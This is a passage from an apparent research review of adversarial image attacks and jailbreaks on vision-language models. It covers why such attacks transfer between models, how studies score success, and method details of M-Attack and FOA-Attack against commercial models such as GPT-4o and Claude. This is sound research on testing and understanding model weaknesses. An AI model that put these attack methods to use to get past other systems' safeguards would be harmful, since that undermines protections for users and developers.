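Fixed targets seem to be only part of the reason such attacks fail. Across the three models in the table other than LLaVA-1.6, the average success rate was 4% with text alone. Adding an image made with the looser target but no restrictions raised it to 13%, and adding one made with the restrictions but a fixed target raised it to 24%. An image made with both the looser target and the restrictions raised it to 46%. The benefit of restricting the image fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that their images had too much freedom.

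One working attack is enough to show that image jailbreaks can transfer, however many other attempts fail. But UltraBreak's victim models differ from its surrogate in many ways, so its results don't show which similarities between models matter. Schaeffer and colleagues' study is much better designed to find that out, though its results apply only to one standard type of attack on fairly small open models.

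Cui and colleagues also tested commercial models, leaving out the most harmful requests. On three small models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, UltraBreak raised average success from 20% to 32%. On GPT-5, the rate was 24% without the attack and 26% with it, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. Cui and colleagues attribute these last two results to model size, describing both models as at least ten times larger than the surrogate. Their tests on open models are consistent with this, since transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger victim, but they didn't have the computing power to try a surrogate comparable in size to the two commercial models.

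## Mathematical accounts of when attacks transfer

Adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested did not transfer between ordinary VLMs. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues proposed an explanation that distinguishes attacks that change a model's input, such as its pixels or words, from attacks that change its representation, the numbers it computes internally. They argue that input attacks tend to transfer because every model receives the same input, while representation attacks don't transfer unless the models' representations happen to align.

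### Two networks that compute the same function

Their proof starts with a network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and then multiplies that list by a readout w to get its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The Qs cancel in its output:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, although their internal values may be very different. This includes the attacker's modified input x + δ, so the attack changes both outputs by the same amount whatever Q is.

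Now suppose the attacker adds a change d directly to the internal list. The first network's output becomes

w · (φ(x) + d) = f(x) + w · d,

and the second network's becomes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + d) = f(x) + w · Qd.

The harm is equal only if w · Qd = w · d. Q can change d, as long as it preserves the readout's response to d.

Here is an invented example with H = 2, in which a positive output means "dog" and Q swaps the two numbers.

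| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the picture | (3, 5) | (5, 3) |
| Readout | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Output after adding (−4, 0) to the representation | −1 | 3 |
| Output after a pixel change that turns (3, 5) into (−1, 5) in the first network | −1 | −1 |

### How much survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation. The strongest representation attack of length ε points straight along the readout, d = εw/‖w‖, and changes the first network's output by ε‖w‖. The fraction of this effect that carries over to the second network is

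R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖².

R is the cosine similarity between w and a randomly rotated copy of w, so it has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. This distribution is symmetric around zero, so the expected transfer is zero. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, which is the variance of R. The average absolute value of R is about √(2/(πH)) when H is large.

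With H = 768, the width of a ViT-B image encoder, the typical size is √(2/2413), or about 0.029. The attack therefore typically has about 3% of its original effect on the second network, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. With H = 4,096, a common width for language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the figure is about 1.2%. The probability that |R| reaches t is at most 2·exp(−(H−1)t²/2), so at H = 768 fewer than one random rotation in two million preserves a fifth or more of the effect.

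The part of the argument about inputs is much less informative than the part about representations. Input attacks transfer perfectly here because the two networks are constructed to agree on every input, including adversarial ones. Real classifiers agree on most ordinary photographs, and the puzzle is why they sometimes agree on altered ones too. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a task on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

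### Experiments on classifiers and language models

In the cleanest experiment, Gupta and colleagues used ten classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers differed only in their random seed. The researchers computed universal perturbations to either the pixels or the numbers at an inner layer. The pixel perturbations were about as successful on the other classifiers as on the one attacked, or slightly less so. The inner-layer perturbations were just as successful on the attacked classifier but failed on the others at every layer tested.

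Still, changing pixels doesn't guarantee transfer. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that universal perturbations transferred much worse than perturbations made for single images, even between two ResNet-18 classifiers with different seeds.

For language models, the representation attack was a soft prompt of 80 embeddings placed before the user's request. These embeddings don't have to correspond to real words. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts to jailbreak eight models from several developers, and tested each prompt on the other models of the same width, since the embeddings wouldn't fit models of a different width. The attacks were unstable across random seeds, and when they worked, it was almost only on the model they were optimised on.

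Soft prompt attacks transferred well between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved four versions from each run, which made 13 models with the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another of these models as on the one they were made to attack. Given the same text, any two of the 13 models had internal representations with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. For independently developed models, the figure was below 0.05.

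Gupta and colleagues also used a second measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), but it is a poor test of their theory. CKA measures how similarly two models relate a set of examples to one another. If the rows of A are one model's representations, the calculation uses only AAᵀ, the table of products between examples. Rotating every representation by a rotation matrix Q leaves this table unchanged, because (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. The two networks in the proof would therefore have a perfect CKA of 1 after a random rotation, even though almost no representation attack would transfer between them. They don't point this out, but it may explain why some independent language models had a CKA as high as 0.99 without sharing a weakness to soft prompts.

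### Experiments on vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues next tested text jailbreaks on 16 VLMs from the Prismatic suite, with three encoder setups and language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They ran eight attacks without images. Each optimised a string of text on two VLMs, using up to 25 harmful requests, then added the string to new requests on the other 14. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 for being both harmful and helpful. All eight strings transferred to other VLMs, though how well depended on the victim model. So VLMs of this type do share weaknesses that a transferred attack can exploit.

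This contrast with image jailbreaks supports the theory, but Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that images have too much freedom predicts it too. A text attack has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, while an image or a soft prompt can vary almost continuously.

In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues applied the attack after the connector. They took the visual tokens that one VLM had computed for an image and optimised noise on those tokens against the language model alone. The altered tokens also jailbroke other VLMs. They conclude that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because of the connectors, since the language models behind them respond similarly enough for an attack to transfer.

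In this case, aligned representations restored transfer for images, but nobody had made a picture that transferred. An attacker would have to insert the tokens inside the victim model, which a user uploading a file can't do. It is also unclear what was aligned. Gupta and colleagues attribute the transfer to alignment just after the connector, but when they measured cosine similarity there, they found no pair of VLMs with similar representations of ordinary images. They found high similarity only at the last layer, between VLMs with the same language model. A better explanation may be that the victims shared a response to the altered tokens. The condition w · Qd = w · d requires only that shared response, so two models can meet it without representing ordinary images similarly.

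### Images that match an embedding

Gupta and colleagues treat a pixel change as an input change for the image encoder but a representation change for the language model. Text reaches the language model through a fixed vocabulary, while an image reaches it through a connector that each VLM learned separately. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of their paper, adds that the same perturbation produces embedding changes at right angles to each other in different VLMs. Without this distinction, the theory taken literally would imply that every image attack should transfer, because every image attack changes pixels and would therefore count as an input attack.

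Gupta and colleagues note that AttackVLM and similar attacks, which do transfer, differ from theirs in several ways. For example, some aim for one particular output instead of compliance with any request, and some only provoke toxic text. The researchers say it is unclear which difference matters for transfer.

Their own equations suggest an answer, though they don't draw it themselves. Let f be the surrogate's image encoder and Q⁻¹f the victim's, so that the two again differ by a rotation. Suppose an attack matches a target image p perfectly, which means f(x + δ) = f(p). Then

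Q⁻¹f(x + δ) = Q⁻¹f(p).

The victim's encoder also gives the altered picture the same embedding as the target, whatever Q is, so the rest of the victim model should describe the target. A jailbreak has no such p, so the equation doesn't help with jailbreaks.

This reasoning allows for partial success, since real attacks don't match their targets perfectly and real encoders aren't rotations of one another. It also fits two results on CLIP-based attacks that the input-representation distinction alone doesn't explain. In AttackVLM, caption matching transferred less well than image matching, and the caption-matched images had embeddings unlike those of real pictures. Huang and colleagues' untargeted perturbation harmed OpenFlamingo's captions far more than LLaVA-1.5's, although the two models share an encoder. That attack pushes embeddings away from the original picture without steering them towards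 another, so different connectors may well react differently. But the explanation came after these results, and nobody has tested it on new ones.

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* describes "feature space attacks", which often transferred best between classifiers. These are easily confused with what Gupta and colleagues call representation attacks, but they change pixels in order to move a model's inner features, while a representation attack changes those features directly. The success of feature space attacks therefore doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues' theory.

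### Shared predictive features in the data

An older explanation starts from the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that predict the class well, even though people don't notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. For two classes with labels y = ±1, a feature h is useful if the average of y · h(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not. If two classifiers learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses them misleads both classifiers.

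Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features are predictive by building a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 picture until a classifier took it for another class, then labelled it as that class. In one version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". Someone learning from the visible content would get almost everything wrong. Yet a new classifier trained on this set correctly labelled 43.7% of ordinary test pictures, against 10% for guessing. When the wrong labels were random, accuracy reached 63.3%.

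Ilyas and colleagues connected this to transfer by training five network designs on the set with fixed wrong labels, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images more often fooled the designs that learned more from the set. Five designs are few, but the experiment links transfer quite directly to learning the same features. It doesn't show that all adversarial images work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations that another researcher designed not to transfer, and these couldn't be used to train a good classifier.

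The explanation also seems to depend on how the models learned. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on fragile features taken from a labelled classifier, both with labels and with three methods that need none. With the least successful method, the models reached only 31% of the accuracy they would have had with the original CIFAR-10 pictures, while the corresponding figure for robust features was 79%.

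Li and colleagues then tested transfer. Adversarial images transferred easily between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network, all trained with labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and the other by contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture. Li and colleagues conclude that the training method matters much more than the network design.

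That conclusion is probably too strong, because all three of those designs are convolutional. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the plain iterated attack on a ResNet-50 was tested against other models. Among the undefended ones, it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, most often and a vision transformer least often. Both were ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

### Similar representations

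Models can also learn the same features but arrange them differently. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so changing one feature disturbs others. An attacker can add up many small disturbances until the network's answer changes.

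In their simplest network, a matrix W turns the input into a representation, and class k has the readout wₖ. The best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

If a second network rotates everything by Q, its matrix is QW and its readouts are Qwₖ and Qwⱼ. The best perturbation becomes WᵀQᵀQ(wₖ − wⱼ), which equals the original Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) because QᵀQ is the identity for a rotation. The kind of rotation that ruins a representation attack therefore has no effect on the best input attack. Input attacks depend on the angles between features, not on the coordinates in which a network stores them.

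Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small synthetic networks by changing how often features occurred together in the training data. When features were independent, networks with different seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when features came in pairs, and to 98% when correlations across all the classes made every network arrange them in nearly the same way. All the networks were over 95% accurate at the same task, so the 5% transfer rate is a counterexample to the idea that input attacks generally transfer.

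The predicted pattern also appeared in real image classifiers, but it was much weaker in networks with more dimensions for representing the classes. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between an attack's predicted and actual effects on uninvolved classes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The transfer rates come from the synthetic networks, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for large encoders.

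*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that text jailbreaks were also more likely to transfer between language models with similar representations, and that training a surrogate on a victim's harmless answers improved transfer. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence for language models, trains a model to have a low CKA with another model to make attacks less likely to transfer. CKA is a more sensible measure for input attacks than for soft prompts because it ignores rotations, which don't stop input attacks from working.

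### Overfitting to the surrogate

The remaining account treats an attack like a student who has memorised the practice exam. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put this in mathematical form. Let E(z) be the average loss that an adversarial image z causes on N surrogates, and P(z) its average loss over all the models that the same kind of training might produce. The attacker can only maximise E but would like to maximise P. If z* is the best possible image for P, the transferability error is P(z*) − P(z), which equals

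[P(z*) − E(z*)] + [E(z*) − E(z)] + [E(z) − P(z)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because z has the highest E. The error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between P and E on any image. More surrogates should narrow that gap. One term in Yao and colleagues' bound shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many surrogates.

They also show that for squared error, P(z) is the error of the models' average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. They recommend strong, diverse surrogates, but warn that an attacker can't maximise both terms at once. The theory measures average loss, but an attacker usually cares how many models make a mistake, so high variance isn't always good for the attacker. Suppose the right output is 1. If two models both output −1, the average squared error is 4 and both are wrong. If one outputs −3 and the other 1, the average squared error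 doubles to 8, although only the first model is wrong.

Some of the best evidence for overfitting comes from attacks that keep the surrogate and change only how they use it. Wang and colleagues compared a standard attack with a version that also uses gradients at nearby images. Both fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate more than 99% of the time, but the second raised success on a vision transformer from 14.5% to 31.9%. Yu and colleagues also improved transfer from a single surrogate by correcting for surrogate-specific bias.

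According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), classifiers trained to resist adversarial images make better surrogates than ordinary ones, because perturbations computed on them target more general features. Attacks don't necessarily transfer better from more robust surrogates, though. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by robustness and tried one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With ten surrogates, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so this test could have missed a moderate effect.

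### What the accounts predict between model families

These explanations partly overlap, but their predictions differ when the surrogate and victim models come from different families. The table applies them to VLMs, which most of the original studies didn't test.

| Account | Transfer should be strong | Transfer should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Input against representation (Gupta and colleagues) | For text attacks, and for attacks on visual tokens if the language models respond alike | For image jailbreaks between VLMs with separately trained connectors |
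| Shared predictive features (Ilyas and colleagues) | Between encoders that learned similar features from similar data, whoever developed them | Between encoders that learned different features, for example through different training methods |
| Similar representations (Stevinson and colleagues) | Between encoders that arrange features at similar angles, and most of all between copies of one encoder | Between encoders with different arrangements, even if both are accurate |
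| Overfitting (Yao and colleagues) | To families represented among many varied surrogates | To families unlike any surrogate, where the bound doesn't apply |

In the last row, P averages over models from the same source as the surrogates, so the mathematics gives no guarantee about a victim built in a different way. Schaeffer and colleagues' results are at least consistent with this, since a jailbreak succeeded when the surrogates were eight near-copies of the victim but failed when they were eight models that varied more.

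For attacks that make a model misdescribe an image, the evidence suggests that transfer depends on both similar encoders and limited overfitting. X-Transfer's success on new CLIP-type encoders fits their similar training, but similarity can't be the only factor. When Xu and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with CLIP as the surrogate, UnivIntruder succeeded more than twice as often as any earlier method. CLIP was no more similar to the classifiers than before, so the improvement must have come from how UnivIntruder used it.

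## How studies decide that an attack succeeded

A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the intended label. Success is harder to define for a VLM, because it can describe the same picture in many ways and its answer to an adversarial image often matches only part of the target. If the target picture shows a child eating cake and the model answers "a person at a table", whether the attack succeeded depends on the study's scoring rule. In one test, changing the rule lowered the success rate from 95% to 13%.

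### Search tests, similarity scores and multiple choice

A search test checks whether the right item appears among the top k results. This avoids judging free text, but the measured success rate depends heavily on k. When Zhang and colleagues tested the full version of AnyAttack on CLIP ViT-B/16, a caption of the target picture ranked first for 14.8% of the MS-COCO images and in the top ten for 48.0%.

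In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025), a targeted attack succeeds when the target text enters the top one or top five, and the top five is easier to reach. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) instead counts correct matches that the attack pushes out of the top k, which gets harder as k grows.

Zhao and colleagues evaluated AttackVLM with similarity scores, which can be applied to free text but depend heavily on the text encoder used. BLIP-2's answers to unaltered pictures scored 0.50 with one CLIP encoder and 0.35 with another. An average score also can't show whether a few attacks worked completely or many worked slightly.

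AnyAttack's test on commercial models used the lenient multiple-choice question described earlier, which counted an attack as successful even if the text was only "partially relevant" to the image.

### Scores from a language-model judge

Several recent studies follow the procedure that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used to test M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. The victim model captions both the adversarial image and the target image. A language model then rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as successful if this rating, called GPTScore, exceeds 0.3.

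That is a low bar, because the judge's instructions describe ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 as "Related but not highly similar" and assign 0.5 to 0.7 to captions that share a subject but differ in perspective or miss details. Li and colleagues also reported results at higher cut-offs for 1,000 images. The table shows the percentage that succeeded on GPT-4o.

| Cut-off | M-Attack | AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|
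| 0.3 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| 0.5 | 61.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 39.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 removes about 30% of M-Attack's successes and 80% of AnyAttack's. The cut-off therefore affects both how strong each attack looks and how large the gap between attacks appears.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a generator that gives other attacks a better starting perturbation. They had two judges rate the same captions from six open VLMs, with a cut-off of 0.5 for success. For one attack, 72.6% of the images passed with Qwen3.8-27B as judge and 82.4% with GPT-6.1 Terra. On a harder set of pictures, the figures were 53.6% and 68.6%. The two judges' ratings were very closely correlated (0.94), but Terra's were 0.12 higher on average.

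Gains in average rating depended less on the choice of judge than gains in success rate did. On the first set of pictures, the new starting perturbation raised the average rating by 0.029 according to one judge and 0.028 according to the other, while it raised the success rate by 3.7 points with one and 2.9 with the other.

Researchers can check a judge against people, but some check it against another AI model. For *VisInject*, Liu and Lao compared their judge, a DeepSeek model, with Claude Opus 4.7 on 110 pairs of answers, though they call this second labeller human. The judge rated the attack's influence one level lower than Claude did on about 30% of pairs, and never reported a planted phrase where Claude found none.

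### Keyword matching

Li and colleagues also proposed KMRScore, which is based on the keyword matching rate. They labelled each target picture with several keywords by hand, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake" for a picture of a kid eating cake. GPT-4o then checks the victim model's description for each keyword or something with a similar meaning. The three thresholds for success are matching 25%, 50% and 100% of the keywords. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), each picture has three keywords, so the thresholds amount to matching one, two and all three.

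Keyword matching still involves judgement, although *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) calls it a "judgment-free" check on the language-model judge. In Li and colleagues' version, GPT-4o decides whether "person" is close enough to "kid", though they reviewed 20% of its decisions by hand. Choosing the keywords also takes judgement. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack, and compared human keywords with keywords chosen by GPT-6 Astra. The two sets gave the same verdict on 87% to 93% of images, depending on the threshold.

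The loosest threshold, a single matching keyword, also counts some matches that probably have nothing to do with the attack. In the same study, the judge passed at most 3% of AttackVLM's images on three commercial models, yet 13% to 17% of the answers matched at least one keyword, perhaps because everyday words suit many pictures. None of the answers matched every keyword.

### The cake example under each rule

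The table gives a plausible verdict on the answer "a person at a table" when the target is a child eating cake.

| Measure | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search test | Either | The test ranks captions and doesn't use the answer |
| Similarity to the target caption | A score, with no pass or fail | Probably a little above the 0.4 typical of unrelated sentences |
| Relevance question | Probably success | A model that sees a person at a table may find "a child eating cake" partially relevant |
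| Judge, cut-off 0.3 | Probably success | The two descriptions share a general theme |
| Judge, cut-off 0.5 | Probably failure | The answer leaves out the cake and the eating |
| Keywords, 25% | Success if "person" counts as "kid" | One keyword of three |
| Keywords, 50% or 100% | Failure | At most one keyword of three |

None of these rules takes the original picture into account. If the original already showed a person at a table, the attack can be counted as a success even though it did nothing. Scoring the answers to unaltered pictures, as Zhao and colleagues did for AttackVLM, shows how often this happens.

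### M-Attack's four scores on GPT-4o

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on GPT-4o with 100 images and scored the results with both the judge and the keywords. The last two columns show the 95% uncertainty for those 100 images and what it would be for 1,000 images with the same rate.

| Measure | Success rate | Range with 100 images | Range with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, cut-off 0.3 | 95% | 89–98% | 93–96% |
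| At least 25% of keywords | 82% | 73–88% | 79–84% |
| At least 50% of keywords | 54% | 44–63% | 51–57% |
| All keywords | 13% | 8–21% | 11–15% |

If every picture had three keywords, 18 answers contained none of them, 28 contained one, 41 contained two and 13 contained all three. The average was 1.5 keywords per answer, so about half of the target's main content appeared in the answers. The judge passed 95 images, but only 82 answers contained a keyword, so at least 13 of the judge's successes contained none.

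The 13% is the best of the four figures for an attacker who needs the model to describe the whole target scene. It may be slightly too strict, because "a toddler with a birthday cake" describes the target well but misses "eating". GPT-4o might not mention every keyword even when shown the target picture itself, so the highest achievable score is probably below 100%. However, an answer can match all three keywords and still describe the original image, for example by mentioning both a dog and a child eating cake. GPT-4o gave similarly mixed answers in Xu and colleagues' test, often naming both a hen and the real subject.

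The 82% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one object to appear in the answer, though some of those matches may be due to chance. AttackVLM's images matched at least one keyword 7% to 9% of the time in this test, and the judge passed only 2% of them.

### The uncertainty of a rate from 100 images

For a success rate p measured on n images, the usual 95% range is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

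For the 54% in the table, the square root is √(0.54 × 0.46/100) = 0.050, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.098, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 64%. This formula is inaccurate for rates near 0% or 100%, so the table uses the Wilson interval, a standard correction. Under the Wilson interval, an attack that never succeeds in 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 4%.

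A small difference between two attacks' success rates may be due to chance. If both succeed about half the time and each is tried on its own 100 images, the gap has to be about 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Trying both attacks on the same images makes smaller differences easier to detect, because an image that is hard for one attack is often hard for the other. Shahgir and colleagues did this with 3,000 image pairs. Their starting perturbation raised another attack's success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol from 26.2% to 30.6%. The 95% range for the improvement was 2.7 to 6.0 points, so even this small gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

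These ranges account only for chance in which images the researchers used, not for the choice of judge, cut-off or keywords, which can easily matter more.

### Other reasons why rates are hard to compare

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. Li and colleagues reported a 95% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-4o, while Wang, Luo and colleagues reported 47% in *SGHA-Attack*. AnyAttack succeeded on GPT-4o 42% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests, but only 0.4% of the time on the six open VLMs that Shahgir and colleagues attacked. Shahgir and colleagues used a higher cut-off, but that can't explain the whole gap, since AnyAttack reached 8.2% on GPT-4o at the same cut-off.

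The choice of images can shift every result in a study. When Zhao, Li and colleagues retested M-Attack-V2 on five commercial models with 1,000 image pairs instead of 100, its success rate fell on all five, including from 61% to 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. All the models had received the same 100 pairs, so if those pairs were unusually easy, they would have raised every rate.

The perturbation budget has a much larger effect. The judge counted M-Attack as successful on GPT-4o 26% of the time with a budget of 4/255, 82% with 8/255 and 95% with 16/255. AttackVLM's original experiment used 8/255, while most of the later tests on commercial models used 16/255, so their main results aren't comparable even if they were scored in comparable ways.

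Prompt wording may also affect whether an attack counts as successful. Zhao and colleagues asked most of their models "what is the content of this image?", while Shahgir and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most 20 words. A long answer has more room for a matching keyword, and a short one may omit content that the model detects only weakly.

Commercial models also change over time, as Zhao, Li and colleagues warn, and so do the judges. With GPT-4o as both victim and judge, M-Attack's success rate was 95% according to the judge and 82% when success meant matching at least one keyword. With GPT-6.1 Sol in both roles, the judged rate was the lower of the two, at 40% against 46%. The newer judge may be stricter, but the victim changed at the same time, so these figures can't show whether the judge caused the reversal.

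An attack's success rate can vary even when a test is repeated within one paper. M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 76% in the main comparison, 72% in a test of step sizes and 58% in a test of perturbation budgets, although the settings for these three results appear to be the same. The models' answers vary from run to run, which may explain part of the difference.

Targeted tests count a vague answer such as "blurry" or "abstract" as a failure. This is correct, because the attacker wanted something specific, but the resulting success rate doesn't show how often the attack disrupted the model. Li and colleagues found that 76% of AnyAttack's failures on Gemini 2.0 were vague answers, compared with 13% on GPT-4o. AnyAttack succeeded on Gemini 48% of the time, so if both Gemini figures come from the same 100 images, about 40 of the 52 failures were vague answers. A study that counted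 any disrupted answer as a success could have reported a rate close to 90% for the same images.

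## Tests on commercial models from different developers

Before 2025, targeted adversarial images rarely misled commercial VLMs. Li and colleagues report that SSA-CWA, an attack from 2023, succeeded on Google's Bard 22% of the time, and that AnyAttack's higher rates came from a lenient multiple-choice question. Their own attack, M-Attack, succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o in 2025, but only 29% of the time on Claude 3.5. Stricter scoring lowers the GPT-4o figure a lot, but under every scoring rule they tried, M-Attack did at least roughly twice as well on GPT-4o as any earlier attack they tested.

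Unless another figure appears, the rates below use a budget of 16/255 and count an attack as successful when the judge's rating exceeds 0.3.

### How M-Attack uses random crops

Li and colleagues began by examining failed attacks. The perturbation values were spread almost evenly over the permitted range, with little visible structure, and about 20% of the victim models' answers were vague. The perturbations had affected the models without conveying the target, so Li and colleagues looked for a way to add recognisable details of the target to the image.

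M-Attack keeps AttackVLM's idea of matching a target image, but it compares pieces of the two pictures and uses three encoders at once. One step goes like this:

1. The program cuts a random rectangle out of the altered picture, covering between 50% and 100% of its area, and stretches it back to full size.
2. It does the same with the target image, using a different random rectangle.
3. Three CLIP encoders embed both pieces, and the program averages the three cosine similarities.
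4. Each pixel value inside the rectangle moves by about 1/255 in the direction that raises this average.

The next step draws new rectangles, and the attack runs for 300 steps. With C and C′ for the two crops of a given step, it raises

(1/3) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(C(x + δ)), fⱼ(C′(p)) ).

The encoders are ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-g/14, where the last number is the width of a patch in pixels.

A crop covering 64% of a picture 224 pixels square is about 179 pixels wide, so stretching it back to 224 enlarges everything by a quarter. ViT-B/32 then cuts the result into patches that are each about 26 original pixels across instead of 32, and the grid starts at a different point. A perturbation that works only when it lines up with one grid will lose its effect. A pattern that still raises the similarity after hundreds of such shifts is more likely to resemble part of the target wherever the grid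 falls. Crops this large always include the centre of the picture, so the target's details build up there.

### Why a better match on the surrogates transferred worse

Li and colleagues switched cropping on and off separately for each picture. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on commercial models. AttackVLM's caption matching had shown the same pattern, which is consistent with attacks overfitting their surrogates.

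Li and colleagues' attacks worked nearly as well when they cropped only the altered picture as when they cropped both it and the target, but most failed when they cropped only the target. Rotating or shifting the altered picture also worked fairly well, but random colour changes did much worse. This supports the explanation about patch grids, because rotating and shifting move the perturbation relative to the grid and colour changes don't.

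Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40%. Sun, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in *DarkLLM* with a different set of surrogates. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 43% of the time with ViT-B/16 alone, 65% with ViT-L/14 alone and 86% with both.

### GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack and four earlier attacks on the same 100 images. The table gives success rates in percent.

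| Attack | Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 16/255 | 95 | 78 | 29 |
| M-Attack | 8/255 | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| M-Attack | 4/255 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| AnyAttack | 16/255 | 42 | 48 | 23 |
| AnyAttack | 8/255 | 13 | 14 | 6 |
| AnyAttack | 4/255 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| SSA-CWA | 16/255 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AttackVLM, best of three surrogates | 16/255 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AdvDiffVLM | see below | 2 | 1 | 0 |

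M-Attack's advantage over AnyAttack depends on the developer. M-Attack still works well on GPT-4o with half the usual budget, but on Claude 3.5 it is barely ahead of AnyAttack even with the full budget. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 images, AnyAttack was slightly ahead on Claude 3.5, with a success rate of 21.1% against M-Attack's 19.4%. At a cut-off of 0.5, both attacks fell to about 5% on Claude 3.5, while M-Attack still reached 44% on Gemini 2.0. So in early 2025, neither attack could reliably make Claude 3.5 describe a chosen scene.

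AdvDiffVLM uses a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, and steers it towards the target while it produces the altered picture. A mask keeps the changes in areas that matter less to a viewer. The attack had almost no success, even though it changed the pictures more than any other attack in the test. It changed each pixel value by an average of 6.4% of the range, slightly more than the most M-Attack could change any single value. The mask may be part of the problem, because M-Attack succeeds by concentrating its changes in the centre, where the main subject usually is.

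Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. M-Attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1, 81% on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, and 35% on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, compared with 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning and standard versions of a model share vision components and reason only over text, so the reasoning starts from the same misleading embeddings. When Zhao, Li and colleagues later varied how long GPT-5 reasoned, M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time at low effort, 96% at medium and 93% at high. With 100 images, that difference could be due to chance.

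### FOA-Attack

M-Attack compares one summary embedding per picture. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* introduced FOA-Attack, which uses the same three encoders but also compares the embeddings of individual patches.

A picture has hundreds of patches, many nearly alike, so the attack first sorts each picture's patch embeddings into three groups and keeps the average of each group. It then solves an optimal transport problem, pairing the altered picture's groups with the target's so that the total distance is as small as possible. The distance between two groups is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

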